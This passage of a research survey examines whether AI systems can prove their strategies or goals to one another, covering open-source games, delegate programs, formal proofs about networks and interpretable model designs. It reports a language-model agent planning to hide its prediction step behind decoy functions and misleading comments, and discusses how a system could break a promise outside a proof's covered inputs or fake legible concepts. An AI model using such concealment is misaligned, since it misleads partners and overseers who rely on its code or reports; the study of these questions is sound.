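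Until recently, the main obstacle was that programs were bad at analyzing unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing. They analyzed it so poorly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored the code and played at random. Language models can write and read such programs.

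### How well models read strategic code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand code. They took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers.

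A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so the researchers removed all comments and replaced the strategies' names with meaningless ones. In a harder version, they also scrambled all function and variable names. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategy names masked and 84.2% of the time in the harder version. Models did worse on programs that make some choices at random.

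Being wrong about one program in eight is a high error rate for a party about to rely on the answer, and the test covered only one very simple opponent. But a system that wants others to understand its delegate can make the delegate easier to understand. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 game-playing programs in a restricted language that lets a program use only what is visible in the game. Independent readers who saw only a plain-language description of each program correctly predicted its move in all 755 situations sampled.

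### Playing through programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, compete for ten rounds by writing programs to play for them. In each round, each agent described a strategy in words, then wrote it as a Python program. The two programs played a ten-move game, and each could read the other's code while playing. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the full history of results.

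The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions:

- **Cooperative** agents were to maximise their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves.
- **Deceptive** agents were to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.
- **Self-interested** agents were simply to maximise their score.

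One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player moved around a small grid collecting coins. A player got 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin was the other player's color, the other player lost 2 points.

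All three types of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive and self-interested agents took only moderate advantage of them, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

Other results fit the argument for legibility less well. The programs analyzed their opponents' code much more in the first round than in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Such a program needs only the history of the game, so it works just as well against an opponent whose code nobody can read.

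This is weaker evidence against legibility than it seems. The agents still saw each other's previous programs between rounds, and a language model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of their later strategies as developed independently of those programs. So the agents may have done some of the reading that their programs would otherwise have done. No comparison group played with the code hidden, so it is hard to tell how much seeing the code helped. Players in a ten-move game can also retaliate, so they need proof less than they would in a single encounter.

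The researchers also simulated what would happen if agent types that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, the self-interested type took over the whole population from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. However, these labels describe the agents' instructions rather than their conduct, so a population allowed to deceive may still have cooperated most of the time.

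One agent planned to predict its opponent's next step in the Coin Game and hide that it was doing so. It planned to use a decoy function, harmless names for the real calculation, and comments describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program had no decoy or comments, and anyone who traced the code could find the prediction step. Misleading names fool readers who rely on them, but o4-mini's score fell by only about four percentage points when the names were scrambled.

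In a separate test, models also avoided the brittleness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that judge how similar the opponent's code is to their own. Although the agents wrote them independently, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. Once both programs had cooperated, they almost always continued to do so.

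### Agents that learn while transparent

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter (2020), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, as showing that transparent learning agents do not converge on cooperation, but that is true of only some of the agents in the paper. Hutter had pairs of very simple agents play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and adjust their strategies after each one. Each agent could predict what the other would do. Its strategy consisted of four probabilities: how often to act on the prediction, and how often to cooperate after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without a prediction.

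Agents that treated their opponent's strategy as fixed eventually always defected. Even pairs that began as near-perfect conditional cooperators drifted away from cooperation after a few hundred adjustments. When the other side nearly always reciprocates, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than checking first, so the agents check less, which reduces the reward for cooperating with them.

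Agents that took into account how their opponent was learning did much better. With suitable settings, they averaged about 29 points, compared with 30 for full cooperation. But they did badly in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that looked further ahead could commit to going straight and force its opponent to swerve. When both tried to outmaneuver each other, they could both go straight, the worst outcome for each.

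### Delegating to a public plan

Two players can also share a delegate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let six language models hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan is public in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because the mediator defects anyway if the other player stays out, and both players get the payoff for mutual cooperation if the other player delegates too.

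The models proposed the plans themselves and voted on them. Across four games, they achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without any mechanism, about 70% with a mediator, and 80% with contracts that included payments between the players. After simulated selection for the best-scoring models, the mediator and contract figures both rose to nearly 100%. This required reading only the plan, not a neural network.

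Some of the weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also sorted the models' stated reasons into 15 categories, and making one's own strategy legible was one of those that almost never came up. This is slight evidence against the idea that current models already tend to make themselves readable.

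Glass goes further and argues that delegates no longer need to be programs. If an AI has to read the opponent's code and summarise it, the players might as well exchange the summaries. In his game, one player holds some money and decides whether to share it equally after reading the other's plain-English strategy. Of nine strategies, the one that shared with exactly those who would share with it scored highest. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. Being misread was expensive, since receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost.

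But in Glass's game, a language model carried out whatever each document said, so the document determined how the player acted. An opaque agent can describe its strategy and then act differently. A plain-language promise can still work if someone else enforces it, as in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, where a judge interprets some of the agreements. By contrast, a computer will execute a program as written, even if its author would by then prefer something else.

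Readable delegates are also easier to exploit. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to beat a fixed opponent in competitive games. Every model won more often when it had the opponent's source code than when it knew only the rules. Hiding the code protected the opponent only partly, because models could reconstruct much of a program's behavior by watching it play, and even these imperfect copies helped them win. A delegate that bargains is therefore at a disadvantage if the other side can read the highest price it would pay. It is safer to agree on the price first and use the delegate only to carry out the deal.

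### A purchase by a 20-line program

Suppose that A, an opaque agent, has agreed to buy a file of soil measurements from B for $800. B has published the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anything in the file changes. A writes a 20-line program, puts $800 into an account for it, and has an independent company run it. The program does the following:

1. Until noon on Friday, it accepts files from B and computes the fingerprint of each.
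2. If a fingerprint matches, it pays B $800, sends the file to A and stops.
3. If no file has matched by noon on Friday, it returns the $800 to A.

B can see from the code that the money can leave the account in only two ways. A's goals make no difference to this. Even if A would cheat B at every opportunity, the program will pay for the right file. But B might want to know several other things:

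| B's question | Can B be sure? |
| --- | --- |
| Will the program pay for the right file? | Yes, from reading it |
| Is the $800 there, and can only this program spend it? | Only if somebody other than A controls the account |
| Could A replace the program before Friday? | Only if the company prevents changes |
| Will A resell the file or use it against B? | No |
| Will A use an honest program next time? | No |

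B shouldn't take A's word for facts about the company's computers, such as whether the account holds the money and whether the program is locked. A signed statement from A would not help much because, as *PCM* (2026) points out, a lying agent can sign its own lie. *PCM* instead has agents attach proofs to their messages, and the receiver checks these proofs with a small program. The evidence for the proofs comes from a signing service that the agent can't control. Here, the company could provide such evidence about the account and the code it is running.

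A has a similar problem, because a program can act only on conditions it can check. It can use the fingerprint to confirm that the file is the one B advertised, but it can't confirm that anybody measured the soil.

Agents are beginning to use delegates of this general kind. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them once as a program in Lean. The surrounding software prevents the program from doing anything the agent lacked permission to do, and people can see what the program can affect without reading its code. People can learn a lot about the program from these limits, but not what the agent will do by other means.

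### Trustworthy parts and untrustworthy wholes

Leskelä made a similar point about simple automatic commitments. Even if the device is transparent, the intelligent agent that built it may have arranged the surroundings so that it can still defect. For example, if A's program pays B when a warehouse sensor reports a delivery, and A controls the sensor, B might never get paid even though the program does exactly what its code says.

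The same doubt applies to making a mind legible one module at a time. Smaller parts should be easier to understand than the whole system, but Leskelä thinks a capable agent's reasoning is unlikely to have parts separate enough to prevent the agent from using trustworthy modules in underhanded ways. Human brains are probably quite modular, and this hasn't made people transparent to each other.

A could appoint a more capable delegate that can handle situations A did not foresee. Companies do something like this when they reward a manager for staying in a market rather than for profit, so that rivals expect the company to compete hard. Leskelä objects that a delegate with different incentives but the same complexity may be no easier to read than the agent that appointed it. A delegate that has to handle more situations loses more of the simplicity that made it useful.

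A small delegate program can therefore secure a deal if it controls everything it promises and can check every condition. It can pay for a file, swap two digital assets or make a move in a game, but it can't guarantee a promise not to attack. In Dai's example of two countries that settle a war by rolling a die, a delegate could roll the die fairly, but the stronger country would still control its army and could ignore a losing roll.

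A merger is even less feasible. A joint successor has to take over everything its parents own and pursue their compromise in situations that nobody listed beforehand. The parents therefore need to check its goal, but a 20-line program only specifies behavior in a few cases. A program that could manage all their resources would probably be about as complex as the parents, and as hard to check. Each parent would also need to know that the other had not kept a hidden copy of itself or a secret reserve. Delegates could transfer listed assets at the same moment, but they could not show that the list was complete.

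Delegates still reduce the pressure on opaque systems to redesign themselves, because they let those systems get part of the gains from cooperation without anyone having to read the systems themselves. The remaining pressure comes mostly from deals that cover everything a system will do, which require evidence about the network itself.

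## Proofs about what a trained network does and wants

A mathematical proof is the most demanding kind of evidence about a network. Proofs suit parties that distrust each other, because one party can search for a proof however it likes and the other only has to check the steps. So far, researchers have proved strong claims about very small networks and weak claims about large ones.

### How understanding shortens a proof

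In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer and about 8,300 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each started from different random weights. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs. The researchers aimed to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

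The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and record the results. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so this is feasible, and it gives the exact accuracy. But it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the possible inputs by 64. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about a billion billion inputs.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues got this knowledge through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's procedure from its weights. Their networks give each number a share of attention, which determines how much it contributes to the answer. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. The networks then copy whatever they attend to. If the input is 12, 50, 30, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention,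 the 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none, so the answer is 50.

Because the network averages over the numbers it attends to, a mix of smaller numbers can't distort its output more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which the network handles separately) and one other. If the network gets all the simplified versions of an input right, it must also get the original input right. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, but it guarantees only 95.3% accuracy.

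Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. Some of them, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as if they were the worst of them | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
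| Also approximate a minor component, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs replace parts of a network with simple descriptions, and must assume that whatever a description leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues could generally prove more about a network that fitted the simple description more closely.

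Worst-case assumptions produce overly loose bounds when errors pass through several steps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes x + y and x − y and then adds the two results. The total is 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a method that tracks only ranges gives −2 to 2 for both x + y and x − y, and therefore −4 to 4 for the total. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method for part of a calculation, the bounds they could prove moved by up to about 6 for a four-layer network and by almost 800 for a six-layer one.

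Gross and colleagues found the same problem within a single layer. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. If so, a large network could be perfectly reliable and still have no short proof of its reliability, and a system would need a different design from the start to prove that it was reliable.

### The state of proofs in late 2026

In 2024, each type of network and task needed a new proof strategy written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of the first network's layers as a combination of a few features. The researchers applied this method to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The errors were too large for the method to prove anything informative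 about the whole model, but it did give informative limits within single layers.

Weaker claims have been proved about much larger networks. The most common claim is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. The largest networks with such proofs appear to be the image classifiers in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which have one to two billion weights. Hu and colleagues designed every layer so that its output can never change by more than its input does. Suppose such a network answers "cat" if its output is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If its output for a picture is 0.5, no change to the picture smaller than 0.5 can turn the answer into "dog".

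This guarantee comes from the design, so it avoids most of the difficulty of analyzing a finished network, but it reduces accuracy. One version of the largest classifier labeled 57% of test images correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a proof that small changes to the image would not change the label. The version trained to withstand changes about seven times as large labeled 41% correctly, and 22.4% both correctly and with a proof.

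The results for language models are weaker. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that the model's first choice for the next word would stay ahead of its other 19 leading candidates under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. When they compared the first choice with the whole vocabulary, they could certify this for only 20 of the 50. By their calibration, the changes are at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. The certificates also aren't strict proofs, because they depend on an error estimate based on sampling, with a safety margin added.

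The strongest claims are about tiny networks. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language descriptions, without any training. They proved that 12 of these networks give the right answer on every input in a stated set. One of the 12 checks card numbers, and its proof covers all 10 quadrillion possible 16-digit strings. The proof took a tenth of a second because the researchers showed that the network only ever enters 145 different internal states.

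Bhattacharjee and colleagues also dealt with rounding, which many proofs ignore. Computers usually round the results of a network's calculations, so a sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. The standard format can represent every whole number up to about 17 million exactly, and the researchers showed that the sums in most of their networks never exceed that limit. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives certificates that hold however much text of a certain kind comes before a document, but only for small networks that calculate without the rounding used in practice. *TorchLean* (2026) is meant to address this problem by defining, running and analyzing networks within the proof-checking language Lean.

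AI systems can now also write many of the proofs. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that Duclaux and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), AI agents translated the opening chapters of a probability textbook into Lean, writing both the formal statements and substantial proofs of the main results. Lean checked the proofs, but it couldn't check whether the formal statements meant the same as those in the book, so other AI agents had to judge that.

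None of these AI-written proofs is about a large trained network. But they make the need to write a proof for every network much less of a problem, and an AI system that wanted to prove something to a rival could presumably write the proof itself. Easier proof-writing doesn't help where no short proof exists, however, and that may be usual for networks whose designers never planned for proofs.

### What B might want A to prove

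Suppose B is considering a deal with A, an AI system built on a large network. B might want A to prove any of three claims:

- A acts as promised on every input in some stated set.
- A acts as promised on all inputs, whatever it encounters.
- A has a particular goal, which it would pursue in all situations, including after it has learned more or built a successor.

A deal may need only a proof that covers a stated set of inputs. Suppose A and B share a power supply, and A promises that its controller will never draw more than 40% of the power. If the controller is a network whose only inputs are ten sensor readings between 0 and 100, a proof for all such readings covers every input it can receive, and B can rely on the promise without knowing A's goals. B might not have to study the whole network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents methods that find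 a smaller circuit inside a network and prove that it agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs.

A network can fail on inputs just outside the stated set that its proof covers. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' networks finds the shortest route between two points, and is exact for distances up to 4,096. For any greater distance, it outputs 4,096 without signaling an error. If A knew where such a limit lay and could influence B's choice of test cases or the later inputs, it could break its promise while its proof remained valid.

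A proof for all inputs would remove this danger. Such a proof is always possible in principle for one pass through a network with fixed-size inputs, because there are finitely many inputs and the calculation always finishes. But it may take too much computing time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that even checking local robustness is NP-complete for a common type of network, so all known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

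But an AI agent that keeps notes, runs code and works for months is more like a general computer program, and the limits for such programs are stricter. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general procedure for deciding any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

To see why, suppose B had a procedure that could decide whether any given program would ever attack B. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in a sealed environment and attacks B if and only if P finishes. B's procedure could then decide whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

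Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs and checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". B can refuse to deal with any system that gets that answer, as DupocBot does when it finds no proof. A then has a reason to restrict itself to designs that B's checker can handle. The theorem therefore fits the argument for legibility fairly well, because the system seeking the deal has to make itself provable. It doesn't settle how much capability A would have to give up, and the same question is open for language models that developers build to be readable.

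### Why behavior does not reveal the goal

Even complete knowledge of A's behavior would not tell B what A wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a goal, which scores the possible actions, and a planner, which turns the goal into behavior. They show that very different pairs of goal and planner produce the same behavior. Suppose A always pays its debts. At least three explanations fit:

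| Goal | Planner | Score for paying | Score for not paying | What A does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay debts | Picks the action with the highest score | 1 | 0 | Pays |
| Avoid paying debts | Picks the action with the lowest score | −1 | 0 | Pays |
| None | Follows a fixed rule to pay | 0 | 0 | Pays |

The three versions of A act identically in every possible situation, so neither more observation nor a proof about their behavior on all inputs can distinguish them.

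Armstrong and Mindermann proved that B can't identify A's goal just by preferring the simplest explanation of A's behavior. Adding two minus signs to a sensible goal and planner describes an absurd agent that reliably does the opposite of what it wants, and this description is barely longer. An explanation with no goal at all can be just as short. To choose between these explanations, B needs assumptions about how A's planner relates to its goal, which B can't get from A's behavior.

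If B only wants to deal with A as it stands, this may not matter, since a system that provably pays its debts in all situations is a safe borrower whatever its goal. It matters a great deal for a merger, because Dai's joint successor would take over A's goal but not necessarily A's planner. Suppose A always pays its debts, but the builders conclude that its goal is to avoid paying them, which fits all the evidence. If they give this goal to a successor that picks the action with the highest score, the successor will never pay.

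B also needs to know what A believes, and the results here are more encouraging. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt on agents whose goal is already known. Suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 works only if a hidden switch is off, and treatment 2 only if it is on. An experimenter tells the agent the probability that the switch is on, and gradually raises it. If the agent changes from treatment 1 to treatment 2 at a probability of 0.6, it must expect the two to do equally well at that point. It therefore believes that treatment 1, when it works, is 1.5 times as effective as treatment 2 when that works (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1).

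If the agent performs almost perfectly throughout, the experimenter can repeat this for many such changes and reconstruct the agent's whole model of the parts of the world that affect its goal. But the experimenter has to know the goal. An agent that considers the treatments equally effective, but values a cure by treatment 1 50% more, perhaps because it earns a commission, would switch at exactly the same point. Levine notes that behavior alone can't reveal both the goal and the model of the world, even in principle. Critch's result that successors must account for each party's beliefs therefore adds to the problem, because B can work out A's beliefs this way only once it knows A's goal.

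If B could somehow prove what A's present goal is, A would have a reason to change that goal before the negotiations. For example, if an AI that hates compromise gets a larger share of the successor, A could make itself hate compromise and then prove that it does. To prevent this, B would need evidence about A's past as well as its present.

### When a goal might be provable

The result about planners and goals applies to an agent seen from outside, but the agent's internals may provide the missing assumptions. Some chess programs, for example, have an explicit function that scores positions and a search procedure that picks the move leading to the best score. Anyone can read the function and check that the search uses it. The absurd explanation then fails because the search selects for high scores, not low ones.

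To prove its goal in this way, A would have to show that its scoring function determines which plan A chooses, that no other part of the system can choose an action, and that A can't rewrite the function later. A's predictions would also have to be sound. If A's goal is for both sides to prosper, but its model of the world always predicts that B is about to attack, A will act like an enemy. Levine makes a similar point about a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but puts a pizza down on a highway because its map is faulty.

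As far as anyone knows, no current language model has such a separate goal component. But there is some evidence that these models have more orderly preferences than one might expect. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a coffee mug or getting $5,000, and asked which they preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, with the options in both orders, and then looked for a single scale of values that would account for the answers.

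The scale correctly predicted 92% of the GPT-4o preferences that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In larger models, the researchers could also use a simple formula to predict the values fairly well from the network's internal activity.

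This is evidence that something like a utility function can form inside a network not designed to have one. If it also guided what the model does, B might be able to read it directly, which would make Dai's proposal to isolate the goal and average it with another one less far-fetched. But the experiment measured what models choose when asked to compare short descriptions, and it didn't establish that the same values guide their actions in long tasks. A scale that gets 8% of the comparisons wrong is also a poor basis for handing over all of one's resources, especially if the errors involve the outcomes that matter most. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that further training can change the values, so a measurement could soon be out of date.

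### Proofs about effects on the world

Another approach is to prove that a system's actions will have acceptable effects, without establishing what its goals are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. When certainty isn't possible, the proof may instead put a limit on the probability of harm, such as one in a million.

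This could work for an opaque AI. If the verifier checks each plan before anyone carries it out, nobody has to understand the network that produced it. A and B could use such a system much as they would use a readable delegate, but for more complicated deals.

However, the proof can be no better than the world model. If the model of a power grid leaves out the fact that overheated lines sag into trees, a controller can cause a blackout despite a valid proof that it won't. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that this obstacle is fundamental because proofs are about symbols, and the physical world is too complex, and our data about it too incomplete, for strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. Defenders of the framework can answer that engineers already rely on approximate models of aircraft and bridges, and that modelers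 can deliberately overstate the danger. That answer is convincing for power grids but much less so for an AI that might persuade people, invent a weapon or start a company.

The specification can be wrong too. Levine imagines a tool that gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one they wanted. A rival may leave such gaps deliberately. If A writes the definition of harm to B, A has an incentive to leave something out. Even if the world model and the specification are both right, a proof about a design does not show that the running system uses that design.

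The hardest part of the world for two rivals, A and B, to model may be each other. Whether A's plan is safe for B depends partly on how B will respond, so if B is opaque, A's proof of safety relies on a guess about B. Each side would also prefer a world model that makes its own plans look harmless. They could probably agree on a model of a power grid or satellite orbits, because both can test its predictions against measurements. But a proof that a merger will turn out well for both would need a model of nearly everything.

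## Language models built to be readable, and what that costs

A network needs a simple structure before anyone can prove much about it, and ordinary training doesn't produce one. Some researchers therefore change the training to make the finished network easier to read. Their experiments also provide the first real figures for c, the cost of legibility. The rough test of when redesign is worthwhile used only invented values for c.

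### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many unrelated functions (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025). A suspected cause is that the network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and the concepts overlap.

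In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this tangle. They trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code, using nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced how many they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily combine pieces of a concept scattered across the network, so training tends to put each concept in one place.

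One of the resulting circuits closes quotation marks. Python accepts both 'hello' and "hello", but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One is active for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is due to end, a component in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
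3. It copies the second neuron's value from that position.
4. If the value is positive, the model writes a double mark. If it is negative, the model writes a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that link them) and 9 connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers were optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing its task in advance.

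Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. But the same two brackets in 40 symbols give 0.05, so the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake on long lists from the circuit, and long lists did cause it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made this mistake.

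A partner would want this kind of knowledge before a deal, because it predicts failures on untested inputs. A hostile reader could also use it, even against opaque systems that share the flaw.

### Measuring legibility and its price

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks like these, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they deleted as many nodes as they could while keeping the model's error below a fixed level, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. When a sparse and an ordinary model predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Each circuit could do its task alone, and deleting it from the full model severely damaged performance.

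Even a small circuit may be hard for people to understand, however. The researchers fully worked through only three, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the bracket circuit, the main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace them without knowing the task. The circuits also didn't fully pass a stricter test, which requires any two signals that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable.

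*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but it makes the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, so a developer can recover some capability by making the network larger. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and large language models have billions.

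Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Much of the difference comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered weights don't fit into such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on regular blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else.

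Better training methods could reduce the penalty, since many neurons in the current models do nothing. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a custom chip could not eliminate the penalty, because the chip would need space for wiring that can carry any weight to any place. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### A readable layer on an opaque network

Other designs give up some legibility to save compute. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five families and finds a trade-off in each. For example, a model that must express everything in named concepts loses any information those concepts don't cover. Many designers therefore add a side channel for that information, which restores capability but leaves part of the model unexplained.

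*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built. It is the largest language model built to be readable that has published details. An ordinary network of about 8 billion weights is followed by a layer that rewrites the network's output as a sum of concepts. The layer learned about 33,000 named concepts from over a trillion words and word pieces of labeled text. Roughly three times as many concepts have no names, because the model developed them itself during training. A leftover term in the sum holds whatever the concepts miss.

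The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of these parts. For instance, "insulin" might get 3 points from a concept named "diabetes treatment", 1 from an unnamed concept and 0.5 from the leftover, for a total of 4.5. At most 160 concepts contribute to any prediction, and only 32 of them have names.

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size, before and after training the models to follow instructions:

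| Model | Average on seven tests, before | Average on six tests, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six ordinary models average 57.8 before instruction training, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower. It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to the concept layer, because the other models learned from different data and had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The difference in compute makes legibility seem to lower scores more than it does. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

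The researchers also trained pairs of much smaller models, with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. They concluded that the layer's performance penalty is small and doesn't grow with scale. With the same list of concepts, the layer makes up 89% of a model with 10 million weights, 4% of Steerling-8B, and less than 1% of the largest models. These comparisons are better evidence than the test scores, but the estimates have wide margins of error, and the layer's large share of the smallest models distorts the trend. The experiments also didn't include a version of Steerling-8B without the layer.

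Making Steerling-8B readable required little sacrifice partly because much of the model remains opaque. Its concept layer shows which concepts produced a word but not why the network activated them. Most of the named concepts are topics, so a partner might learn that "contract law" contributed to a sentence but not whether the system would honor a contract. About 11% of the influence on the output goes through the leftover term. Madsen and colleagues tried removing that term, but the model lost so much capability that they restored it.

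In an online discussion titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that training a model to activate the right labels might make it look readable even if the labeled concepts don't drive its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, since the scores are sums of their contributions. But the network could reach a decision in its opaque part and then activate whichever concepts produce the right words. The objection therefore still applies to how the model reaches its decisions, which is what a partner most wants to know.

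### How large the gains would have to be

Under the earlier test, redesign is worthwhile if q × V × (1 − a) > c, where V is the gain from deals that need proof, q is the chance that the other side can check the proof, a is the share of V that substitutes already provide, and c is the cost of redesign. The new figures give several estimates of c. For each, the table shows how large V must be for redesign to be worthwhile in the earlier favorable case (q = 1, a = 0.2) and unfavorable case (q = 0.5, a = 0.6).

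| Basis for the estimate | c | V needed, favorable case | V needed, unfavorable case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept layer's share of the weights in the largest models | 1% | 1.3% | 5% |
| The same share in Steerling-8B | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| Steerling-8B's lower test scores | 11% | 14% | 55% |
| Weight-sparse model needing 100 times the compute | 99% | 124% | 495% |

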